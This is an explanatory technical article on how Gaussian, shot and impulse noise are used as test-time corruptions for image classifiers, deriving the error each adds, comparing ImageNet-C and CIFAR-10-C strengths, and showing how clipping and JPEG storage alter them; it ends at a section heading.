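# Gaussian, shot and impulse noise as distribution shift for vision models, and how their strengths are chosen

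## Noise as a change between training and test images

Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are random changes to the pixel values of an image. In ordinary cameras, Gaussian noise appears in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete photons, and impulse noise comes from bit errors. Researchers also add these kinds of noise to test images to find out how a vision model trained on fairly clean images performs on noisy ones. Such a change is called a noise corruption as long as the correct label of the image stays the same.

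Each noise has a strength parameter that sets how much it alters the image. For Gaussian noise this is a standard deviation, for shot noise a photon scale, and for impulse noise the fraction of values replaced. A standard deviation of 0.1 has no obvious relation to a fraction of 0.1, so one question is how to make strengths comparable across noises. Another is what we can learn from noise tests about a model's accuracy and about methods that flag unfamiliar inputs. The hardest question is how to choose strengths for training, tuning or testing a model when nobody knows what noise its inputs will contain in use.

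### Images, classifiers and accuracy

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, for red, green and blue. Files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is then an array of 150,528 numbers.

A classifier is a function f that takes such an array x and returns one label, for example "frog", from a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard collection for this work, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, on which researchers usually test. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with ten classes and 10,000 test images. Accuracy is the probability P(f(x) = y) that the classifier returns the correct label y for an image drawn at random from some population. The test distribution is the population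 on which people will judge or use the model, and a test set is a finite sample from it.

Most machine learning theory assumes that training and test inputs follow the same distribution. If they do, a developer can set aside some training images and use the accuracy on them to estimate test accuracy. Adding noise only to the test images breaks this assumption.

### Covariate shift

"Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input. Write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, define covariate shift by two conditions:

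- q(x) ≠ p(x): the inputs have a different distribution.
- q(y|x) = p(y|x): given an input, the probabilities of the labels are the same as before.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but the labels mean the same thing. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change, and from concept shift, in which the relation between image and label changes.

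A change in x alone can harm real models because they fit the data only approximately, and mostly where the training data lie. It would not harm a model that had captured p(y|x) correctly for every possible x. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, illustrate the problem by fitting a straight line to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. One setting of their method controls how much extra weight goes to the training points that resemble test points. Choosing that setting by ordinary cross-validation, which measures error on held-back training data, gave a mean test error of 0.356. Weighting the held-back points by the ratio q(x)/p(x) reduced it to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got when they used the test error itself to choose the setting.

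The remedy requires some knowledge of q, if only from unlabelled test inputs, and someone who does not know what noise to expect lacks that knowledge. If the noise is strong, nearly all the weights would also be close to zero, because hardly any clean photograph resembles a very noisy one.

### When noise destroys the evidence for the label

Schneider and colleagues describe the covariate shift in corrupted test sets as introduced "by design", which is a fair description for light noise but not for heavy noise. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* helps explain why. Storkey describes a "domain shift", in which the label depends on a hidden input x₀ but the observer receives only a transformed version x. Here x₀ is the clean image and x is the noisy one. The relation between x₀ and the label stays fixed, but the observer can infer from x only an average of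 p(y|x₀) over all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is given x.

With a little noise, every plausible clean original of a frog picture still shows a frog, and the label is as certain as before. With more noise, the plausible originals begin to include toads, then leaves, and the probabilities spread out. In the limit, impulse noise replaces every value in the array, and x carries no information about y. With 1,000 equally common classes, no classifier could then get more than 0.1% right on average. The data file still has the label "frog" because whoever made the test set copied it from the clean image. Since p(y|x) changes gradually as the noise gets stronger, there is no single strength at which covariate shift ends.

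*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, leaves out the strongest of five corruption levels because, judged by eye, the object is often no longer visible. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment to test whether distorted images still contained enough information to classify them. Models had done badly on its six artificial distortions, so the researchers trained a large model further on images with those same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. None of the six is a pixel noise, but the method would work for noise too. High accuracy after this training shows that the information was there, but low accuracy is inconclusive because the model may just have failed to find it.

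Copying the label from the clean image also matters. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) examines labels that come from the corrupted input instead. On CIFAR-10, changes in brightness hardly affected the distribution of labels, but coarse pixelation pushed many images towards a few classes, and the drift grew with severity.

Covariate shift depends on the training set as well as on the noise. Li and colleagues argue that adding noise or blur "can no longer be considered a distribution shift" for models trained on huge collections of web images, because these already contain noisy and blurred pictures. They found examples in LAION, one such collection, and measured the distance between its image features and those of two corrupted test sets. The distance was about 40 for the older set, which uses ordinary noise and blur, and about 70 for their own.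 Their claim is too strong under the formal definition, since a test set in which every image is noisy still has a different q(x) from a training set in which a few are. But the shift is smaller than for a model trained on ImageNet alone, so a good score on noisy images is weaker evidence that a web-trained model can handle something new.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

"Robustness" has at least two meanings in this literature. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate them with two formulas. Let D be the distribution of clean labelled images and C a set of corruptions, each of which is a function c that turns a clean image into a corrupted one. Corruption robustness is

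E over c from C of [ P(f(c(x)) = y) ],

where E stands for the average. In words: pick a corruption at random, apply it to a random image, and ask how often the classifier is right. Ideally C would give each corruption the frequency it has in the world. In practice benchmarks weight their corruptions equally, which is a convenience and no estimate of how often cameras meet fog or noise.

Adversarial robustness is

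min over δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y).

Here δ is an array of small changes to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ is a measure of its total size, and b is a small budget. The minimum takes the place of the average, so the formula gives accuracy under the most damaging change within the budget. (As written, a single δ has to serve for all images. In most experiments the attacker computes a fresh δ for each one.)

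Finding that δ requires knowledge of the particular classifier, or at least the ability to query it. Random noise requires neither, and the same noisy image can be used to test any model. Random noise can also be much larger. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on an array of 150,528 numbers has a Euclidean length of about 39, while an attacker who may change each number by at most 4/255 can reach a length of only about 6. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) classifies common corruptions as safe, meaning that they preserve the true label even when the corrupted image is far from the original. A model can therefore do well on noise many times larger than an attack that causes it to misclassify an image. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are still related. Wang and colleagues cite work in which training on adversarial noise improved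 accuracy on common corruptions.

### Out-of-distribution detection

Both kinds of robustness concern whether the classifier gives the right label. Out-of-distribution detection is used to decide whether to trust that label. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold.

Which images an out-of-distribution detector should flag is partly a matter of convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for these detectors, counts an image as out of distribution if it belongs to none of the classes that the classifier knows. A blurry image of a dog therefore counts as in-distribution if the classifier knows the class "dog". *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a newer detector, follows the same rule. Under this convention, a detector that flags a noisy image of a frog has made a mistake. Someone using the system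 might still want the warning, especially if the classifier gets most noisy frog images wrong.

*OpenOOD v1.5* formally defines a distribution as out-of-distribution when its mass lies where the reference distribution has almost none. Very noisy photographs come close to meeting that condition whatever they depict, so the definition does not quite settle whether noisy images of familiar classes are out-of-distribution. The terminology is also inconsistent, as Li and colleagues use "OOD" for corrupted images of familiar classes, which Zhang and colleagues count as in-distribution.

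### ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence on noise comes from one benchmark and its relatives. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 main types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
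| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), and the benchmark assigns a strength parameter to each level. The result is 75 corrupted copies of 50,000 images, or 3.75 million images in total. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10. Severity levels can be compared only within a type, so fog at level 3 may be much harder than brightness at level 3. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging.

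ImageNet-C's creators intended its images for testing and asked researchers not to train on them, since a model fitted directly to the 15 corruptions would seem more robust than it is. Anyone who does train on them should say so clearly. Training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed. The creators also supplied one extra corruption per group for choosing settings. The extra one in the noise group is speckle noise, which tends to be larger where the image is brighter. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The benchmark is still in regular use, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it runs, lists it among the standard tests.

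Noise is practical for this kind of testing because it takes almost no effort to add to existing images, whereas ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, needed new pictures of every class. The noisy images keep the labels of the clean ones. Each noisy image also has a clean version, so a fall in accuracy cannot be due to a different choice of subjects, as it can when researchers compare two separately collected test sets.

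Noise strength can also be set to any value, not just one of five levels. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) controls the amount of covariate shift by varying the standard deviation of noise applied during training. At a standard deviation of 0.10, test accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, and at 0.15 the failures were severe and varied widely between runs. Making the classes very unequal in size, with no noise, lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

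### Three measures of how much an image has changed

Strength parameters come in different units, so researchers need some common measure of the damage. The simplest is the root-mean-square error, or RMS error. For a clean image with values x₁ to xₙ and a noisy version with values x′₁ to x′ₙ,

RMS error = √( (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ).

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses RMS error in decibels. On the 0 to 1 scale it equals −20 log₁₀(RMS error), so a lower value means a noisier image. An RMS error of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, gives 20 dB. Halving the error to 0.05 raises the PSNR to 26 dB. Because PSNR depends only on RMS error, reporting both adds no information.

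Structural similarity, SSIM, does. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed it on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, so that loss of structure should predict perceived quality better than the size of the error. In natural images neighbouring pixels depend strongly on one another, as Wang, Bovik and Sheikh, in *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment*, observe, and independent noise on each pixel disrupts that dependence. SSIM compares small patches at the same position in the two images. If the patches have means μ and μ′, variances v and v′, and covariance k, then

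SSIM = [(2μμ′ + C₁)(2k + C₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂)],

where C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The score for the whole image is the average over patches, and identical images score 1.

If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives an RMS error of 0.1 in every part of the picture, but SSIM varies with the content. For a patch of grass whose own values have standard deviation 0.2, the formula gives an SSIM of about 0.89. For a patch of clear sky with standard deviation 0.01, it gives about 0.10, because the noise is much larger than the patch's own variation. SSIM can also differ between kinds of distortion that have the same mean squared error. Wang's slides *Image Quality Assessment* show four distorted versions of one picture, each with a mean squared error of 225 on the 0 to 255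 scale (a PSNR of 24.6 dB), whose SSIM scores range from 0.688 to 0.989.

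## How the three noises are generated and how much error each adds

The RMS error of each noise follows from its recipe, its strength parameter and the average brightness of the clean images. Each recipe divides the pixel values by 255, applies its own random change, clips the result and multiplies by 255. Clipping, written clip( ) below, sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The formulas and strengths here come from the Python package YAMLE, which includes an adapted version of the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich published with ImageNet-C. The adapters list three changes: they allowed other image sizes, removed an adversarial attack and rewrote motion blur. None of these alters how the noise functions work.

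### The recipes

Gaussian noise imitates the small electrical disturbances in a camera's sensor and amplifier. The recipe is

x′ = clip(x + e),

where e is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. The program draws a new e for every number in the array, so the red, green and blue values of a pixel move independently and a grey wall acquires coloured grain. The spread of e is the same for dark and bright values.

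Shot noise occurs because a sensor counts photons. A spot that should receive ten photons on average may receive seven in one exposure and thirteen in the next. The recipe is

x′ = clip(Poisson(cx) / c).

The program first multiplies the pixel value x by the photon scale c, which gives an expected number of photons. It then draws an actual number from the Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and divides by c to return to the original scale. The photon scale is therefore the average count for a white value. A smaller c means more noise, because a small count varies more in proportion to its size. At c = 60 a white value typically varies by about 13%. At c = 3 it varies by 58%, and every value in the image comes out as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A black value has an expected count of zero and stays black. (The recipe treats stored pixel values as proportional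 to the amount of light, which they are not in ordinary image files.)

Impulse noise imitates bit errors and dead pixels. Each value stays the same with probability 1 − c, becomes 0 with probability c/2 and becomes 1 with probability c/2. Hendrycks and Dietterich call their version "a color analogue" of salt-and-pepper noise, which is black and white. The noise is coloured because each channel is sampled separately, so a pixel's green value may become 1 while its red and blue values stay the same. The share of pixels that change is therefore larger than c. At c = 0.27, the highest strength in ImageNet-C, about 61% of pixels have at least one replaced value.

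Speckle noise, the held-out noise, has the recipe

x′ = clip(x + xe),

with e again normal with standard deviation c. It is Gaussian noise multiplied by the pixel's own value, so it leaves black alone.

The error from three of the four noises therefore depends on brightness. The typical error of shot noise grows with the square root of x, and that of speckle noise grows in proportion to x. Impulse noise is equally likely to replace any value, but the size of the change depends on how far the value was from 0 or 1. The typical error of Gaussian noise is the same at every brightness before clipping.

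### One pixel under each noise

Suppose an orange pixel has red 0.8, green 0.4 and blue 0.1, and the draws from the normal distribution for the three colours are 0.5, −1.5 and −1 standard deviations. At ImageNet-C's severity level 3, Gaussian noise (c = 0.18) adds 0.09, −0.27 and −0.18. Blue would fall to −0.08, so clipping sets it to 0. With the same draws, speckle noise (c = 0.35) changes the original values by +17.5%, −52.5% and −35%.

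For shot noise with c = 12, the expected photon counts are 9.6, 4.8 and 1.2. Suppose the actual counts are 11, 3 and 2. For impulse noise with c = 0.09, suppose only the green value changes, to 1. At this strength, about three pixels in four do not change at all.

| Noise | Strength parameter | New red, green, blue | RMS error to expect for each, before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.18 | 0.89, 0.13, 0 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
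| Shot | 12 | 0.92, 0.25, 0.17 | 0.26, 0.18, 0.09 |
| Impulse | 0.09 | 0.80, 1, 0.10 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.19 |
| Speckle | 0.35 | 0.94, 0.19, 0.065 | 0.28, 0.14, 0.035 |

The last column averages over many possible draws, so an impulse error of 0.15 for green means that the value usually does not change and occasionally changes by 0.4 or 0.6.

### The mean squared error of each noise

The mean squared error is easier to derive than its square root, the RMS error. E[x] is the average pixel value over the clean images, and E[x²] is the average squared pixel value. The derivations ignore clipping for now.

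**Gaussian.** The error is e itself. Its mean is 0 and its variance is c², so the mean squared error is c².

**Shot noise** replaces each pixel value x with a Poisson count of mean cx, divided by c. The count's variance is also cx, and dividing the count by c divides its variance by c², which leaves x/c. The result has mean x, so there is no systematic error to add, and the mean squared error over all pixel values is E[x]/c.

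**Impulse.** A value that becomes 0 has a squared error of x², and a value that becomes 1 has a squared error of (1 − x)². Each happens with probability c/2. The expected squared error is

(c/2)x² + (c/2)(1 − x)² = c(x² − x + 1/2),

and averaging over pixel values gives c(E[x²] − E[x] + 1/2).

**Speckle.** The error is xe, with variance x²c². The average is c²E[x²].

If E[x] = 0.45 and E[x²] = 0.27, which are plausible averages for photographs, the mean squared errors are c² for Gaussian noise, 0.45/c for shot, 0.32c for impulse and 0.27c² for speckle. Doubling the strength parameter c therefore doubles the RMS error of Gaussian and speckle noise, raises that of impulse noise by about 41%, and lowers that of shot noise by about 29%.

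The same formulas give the strength at which each type of noise produces a given RMS error. An RMS error of 0.1 requires a Gaussian standard deviation of 0.1, a photon scale of 45, a replaced fraction of about 0.031 or a speckle standard deviation of about 0.19. Replacing a tenth of the values produces an RMS error of 0.18, compared with 0.1 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Noise strengths that produce similar errors on average over a dataset can produce different errors on a particular image. At the level-3 strengths used above, shot noise has an RMS error of about 0.13 on a dark photograph (average pixel value 0.2, average squared value 0.06) and 0.24 on a bright one (0.7 and 0.52). For speckle noise, the errors are 0.09 on the dark photograph and 0.25 on the bright one. Impulse noise gives 0.18 and 0.17, and Gaussian noise gives 0.18 on both.

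### The published strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich used different noise strengths for different image sizes. One set applies to the 64-pixel images in Tiny ImageNet-C and ImageNet 64×64-C, the smaller editions of the benchmark, and another applies to the 32-pixel images in CIFAR-10-C.

| Image size | Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
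| | Shot | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| | Impulse | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| | Speckle | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 64 pixels | Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| | Shot | 250 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| | Impulse | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| | Speckle | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR (32 pixels) | Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | Shot | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
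| | Impulse | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Speckle | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The same level number means very different amounts of noise in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, at 0.10, lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. Each Gaussian strength in ImageNet-C is about 1.5 times the previous one, while the last two increases in CIFAR-10-C are only 11 to 13%.

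Smaller images need weaker noise if the object is to remain visible. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a 224-pixel photograph to 32 pixels and cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to one seventh, because the noise mostly cancels within each block. Gaussian noise of 0.38 would fall to about 0.05, which is between levels 1 and 2 of CIFAR-10-C. A standard deviation of 0.10 therefore hides more of the object in a 32-pixel image than in a large one. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned in the first version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* that robustness on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. The final version nevertheless came with CIFAR-10-C, which takes far less compute to run.

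### How closely the noises match

The formulas give the following RMS errors for these strengths, before clipping and with the same assumed averages for all three image sizes.

| Image size | Noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | Shot | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| | Impulse | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
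| | Speckle | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 64 pixels | Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| | Shot | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | Impulse | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| | Speckle | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR (32 pixels) | Gaussian | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | Shot | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | Impulse | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
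| | Speckle | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

At level 3, the ImageNet strengths are 0.18 for Gaussian noise, 12 for shot noise and 0.09 for impulse noise, and they produce similar RMS errors of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.17. The errors from Gaussian and shot noise stay within about 15% of each other at every level. Impulse noise adds slightly more error than the other two at the lowest level and clearly less at the highest.

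The three noises are less closely matched on CIFAR. Impulse noise adds the most error at every level, about 1.5 to 1.9 times as much as shot noise. Level 3 impulse noise (0.10) is closer to level 5 shot noise (0.09) than to level 3 shot noise (0.07). If a CIFAR model copes worse with impulse noise than with shot noise at the same level, this difference in size may be the reason.

### What clipping changes

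Clipping reduces errors by moving out-of-range values back towards their original values. The effect is strongest for values near 0 or 1. Clipping removes half of the Gaussian errors in black values, for example, because those values cannot get any darker.

Calculating the effect requires the whole spread of pixel values, since the two averages do not say how many values lie near the ends. One simple spread with the assumed averages has density 0.9 + 1.8x − 2.4x², which is highest in the darker midtones and lowest at white. With this spread, the severity 5 errors on ImageNet become:

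| Noise | Strength parameter | RMS error before clipping | RMS error after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Shot | 3 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Impulse | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Speckle | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Clipping does not change impulse noise because its new values are already 0 or 1. It reduces the error from Gaussian and shot noise by about a fifth, which brings all three to nearly the same error. The large gap at level 5 in the unclipped figures is therefore mostly due to leaving out the clipping that the program performs.

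Clipping also biases the errors. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.38, black values average 0.15 and white values 0.85, which reduces the image's contrast as well as adding grain. Shot noise at c = 3 leaves black at 0 but lowers white to an average of 0.78. Tests at severity 5 therefore also involve some change in contrast or brightness.

Clipping matters much less on CIFAR. It reduces Gaussian noise of 0.10 only to about 0.096, and the gap between impulse noise and the other two types remains.

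Rounding has an even smaller effect. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 whole numbers, so the program has to convert the noisy result to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest one adds an RMS error of about 0.001, and dropping the fraction adds about 0.002. Both errors are much smaller than even the weakest noise in the benchmark.

### Checking the formulas against measurements

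*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse et al., 2026) reports the PSNR of several corruptions, averaged over 500 images for each type and level. It uses these figures to set the strengths of its own corruptions in a study of models that base each prediction on a list of named concepts. The Gaussian images came directly from the published CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C files, so the measurements test the formulas on the images people actually use.

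For CIFAR-10-C the agreement is very close. The column with clipping uses the same assumed spread of pixel values as before.

| Level | Standard deviation | PSNR from the formula (dB) | With clipping (dB) | Measured (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.3 |

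The measurements also confirm that the Gaussian strengths in the adapted code were used to make the published CIFAR files. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) found the same thing in *ConwayNet*. They added Gaussian, shot and impulse noise to test images themselves, clipped and rounded the output, and got the same results as with CIFAR-10-C. They made their own noise so that they could add four levels beyond the benchmark's standard five.

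The impulse formula also matches measurements to within about 0.1 dB. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues made their own salt-and-pepper noise by replacing 1%, 3%, 7%, 13% and 22% of pixels. They changed all three colour values of a pixel together, which produces black and white dots instead of coloured ones but leaves the average squared error the same. For ImageNet photographs, the formula predicts 24.9, 20.2, 16.5, 13.8 and 11.5 dB, and they measured 24.9, 20.1, 16.4, 13.7 and 11.4 dB.

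These figures also support the assumed averages, because the prediction depends on E[x²] − E[x] + 1/2 being about 0.32. Their measurements of random pixel dropout help estimate E[x²] separately. If a dropped pixel turns black, its squared error is x², and the measured values (26.2 dB when 1% of pixels drop out) imply an average of about 0.24. The true average should be somewhat higher, because averaging decibels over images gives the geometric mean of their squared errors, which is below the ordinary mean when some images are darker than others. The assumed value of 0.27 is consistent with this.

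However, the formula is clearly wrong for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It predicts PSNRs from 21.9 dB at level 1 to 8.4 dB at level 5, but the measured values run from 24.5 to 13.4 dB. The published images are much less noisy than their strength parameters imply. At level 5, the measured PSNR corresponds to an RMS error of 0.21, little more than half the nominal 0.38. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 0.08, measures 22.1 dB in CIFAR-10-C and 24.5 dB in ImageNet-C.

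Clipping cannot account for this. It removes the most error from an image containing only pure black and pure white values, where it cuts the squared error by about half. That would raise the PSNR by about 3 dB, to 17.9 dB at level 3, 14.7 dB at level 4 and 11.5 dB at level 5. The measured values are higher, at 18.4, 15.8 and 13.4 dB. Ordinary photographs would gain far less from clipping because most of their values lie between those extremes.

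### What JPEG storage does to noise

The two benchmarks also differ in image format. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released the small images in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* as plain numerical arrays. The ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the noise.

How much noise it removes can be estimated from the way JPEG treats colour. An encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness value,

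Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

and two colour differences. Many encoders then keep only one value of each colour difference for every square of 2 by 2 pixels, because people hardly notice fine detail in colour. Noise that differs between the three channels is largely colour noise, so this step averages much of it away.

Suppose that each channel has independent noise with variance c². After the colour step, the noise in a channel consists of two uncorrelated parts:

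- the channel's own noise, averaged over the four pixels of the square, with variance c²/4
- the variation of the brightness noise within the square, with variance 3/4 × 0.447c², where 0.447 is the sum of the squared weights in the formula for Y.

The total is about 0.585c². The squared error falls by some 41%, and the PSNR rises by 2.3 dB. Combining this with clipping gives predictions much closer to the measurements:

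| Level | Formula alone (dB) | With clipping (dB) | With clipping and shared colour (dB) | Measured (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |

The remaining differences, at most 0.7 dB, are in the expected direction, because JPEG also discards some fine detail in brightness and a program that opens the file has to clip the values again. This explanation rests on a calculation that assumes the files share colour values between pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the files as "lightly compressed", which does not settle whether that assumption is right. Anyone with the files could check the JPEG headers, which record how the encoder stored colour.

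If the explanation is right, the errors from the three noises on ImageNet should still roughly match after the images are stored. Shot and impulse noise also act on each channel separately, so they should lose about the same share of their error as Gaussian noise. But storage lowers the absolute levels, so a researcher who trains a model with Gaussian noise of 0.38 and tests it on ImageNet-C at level 5 has trained it on considerably stronger noise than the test contains.

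Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that storing noisy images as JPEGs can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, choosing a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4 at random for each image. They then tested it on images with noise added in memory and on the published JPEG files. At Gaussian level 5, the network classified 57% of the in-memory images correctly, but only 10% of the JPEGs. It classified one uncompressed noisy picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed version as a submarine, though a person can barely see the difference.

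Averaged over the five levels, the accuracies were:

| Training | Test images | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In memory | 40.3% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary | Stored JPEG | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| With Gaussian noise | In memory | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| With Gaussian noise | Stored JPEG | 40.3% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points on the in-memory images, but by only 3 to 4.5 points on the stored images. The noise-trained network seems to have learned to handle noise that is independent in every pixel and channel, whereas JPEG compression makes neighbouring pixels share some of their noise. The ordinary network had never learned to handle either kind, and its accuracy was only about 4 points lower on the stored images.

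Ford and colleagues attribute the whole difference to compression, but some of their other results suggest that something else, perhaps image size, may have contributed. The ordinary network lost 9 points on defocus blur and 7 on frosted-glass blur, more than on any of the noises, although a blurred image has little fine detail for JPEG to damage. Inception v3 normally takes 299 by 299 pixel images, while the standard ImageNet-C files are 224 by 224. A blur of fixed width in pixels is milder on a larger image, and enlarging a stored file spreads its noise over neighbouring pixels. Testing the same 224-pixel images before and after compression would separate the effect of compression from that of image size.

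The stored images are closer to the clean originals than images with noise added and clipped in memory. At Gaussian level 5, their RMS error is about 0.21 instead of 0.30. Both networks nevertheless did worse on the stored images, which counts against RMS error as a measure of difficulty, whatever the cause.

Two papers may both report accuracy on "ImageNet-C noise" but have tested different images, because one used the saved JPEG files and the other added the noise in memory. Ford and colleagues warned that future work should take care over this distinction when comparing methods, and noted that two earlier papers, including the 2018 version of the benchmark paper, had used the JPEG files. Tools for adding the noise in memory are easy to get. For example, the PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* has a function that takes a 224-pixel array and returns a noisy array of the same shape,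 without saving a file. TensorFlow has its own re-implementation of the benchmark. According to its release notes, version 3.1.0 corrected the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing, so scores from earlier copies may not be comparable with later ones.

### How Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the levels

The benchmark paper includes several levels because corruptions occur at different intensities in the world, but it gives no rule for choosing the numbers. An appendix shows a frog under all five levels of impulse noise and describes the range across the benchmark as "from negligible to pulverizing". The 2018 version has a similar picture of a fish and also gives no rule. By contrast, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues set target ranges for PSNR and SSIM before they tested any model on their own corruptions.

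Matching RMS errors could have produced the ImageNet strengths, at least for the first three levels. It could hardly have produced the CIFAR strengths, because impulse noise there has up to 1.9 times the error of shot noise. If the same people used the same method for both sets, that method was probably not RMS matching and only happened to produce closely matching errors on ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Dietterich may have adjusted the strengths by eye, or until some model's error rates were about the same for each noise. AlexNet's error rates, averaged over the five levels of ImageNet-C, are compatible with the second possibility: 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 89.4% for shot and 92.3% for impulse. Speckle noise is slightly easier at 84.5%. But AlexNet already misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, and no error rate can exceed 100%, so several quite different sets of strengths would give averages in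 the high eighties or low nineties. Hendrycks and Dietterich would also have had less need to divide each model's errors by AlexNet's if they had tried to make all 15 types equally hard.

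## Matching strengths by perceived quality or by model error

Two noises with the same RMS error change the pixel values by the same amount, but one may look much worse or reduce a model's accuracy far more. Researchers have therefore tried matching strengths by structural similarity to the clean image, by the accuracy of human viewers, or by the accuracy of a chosen model. Strengths that match on one of these measures usually differ on the others.

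### Structural similarity

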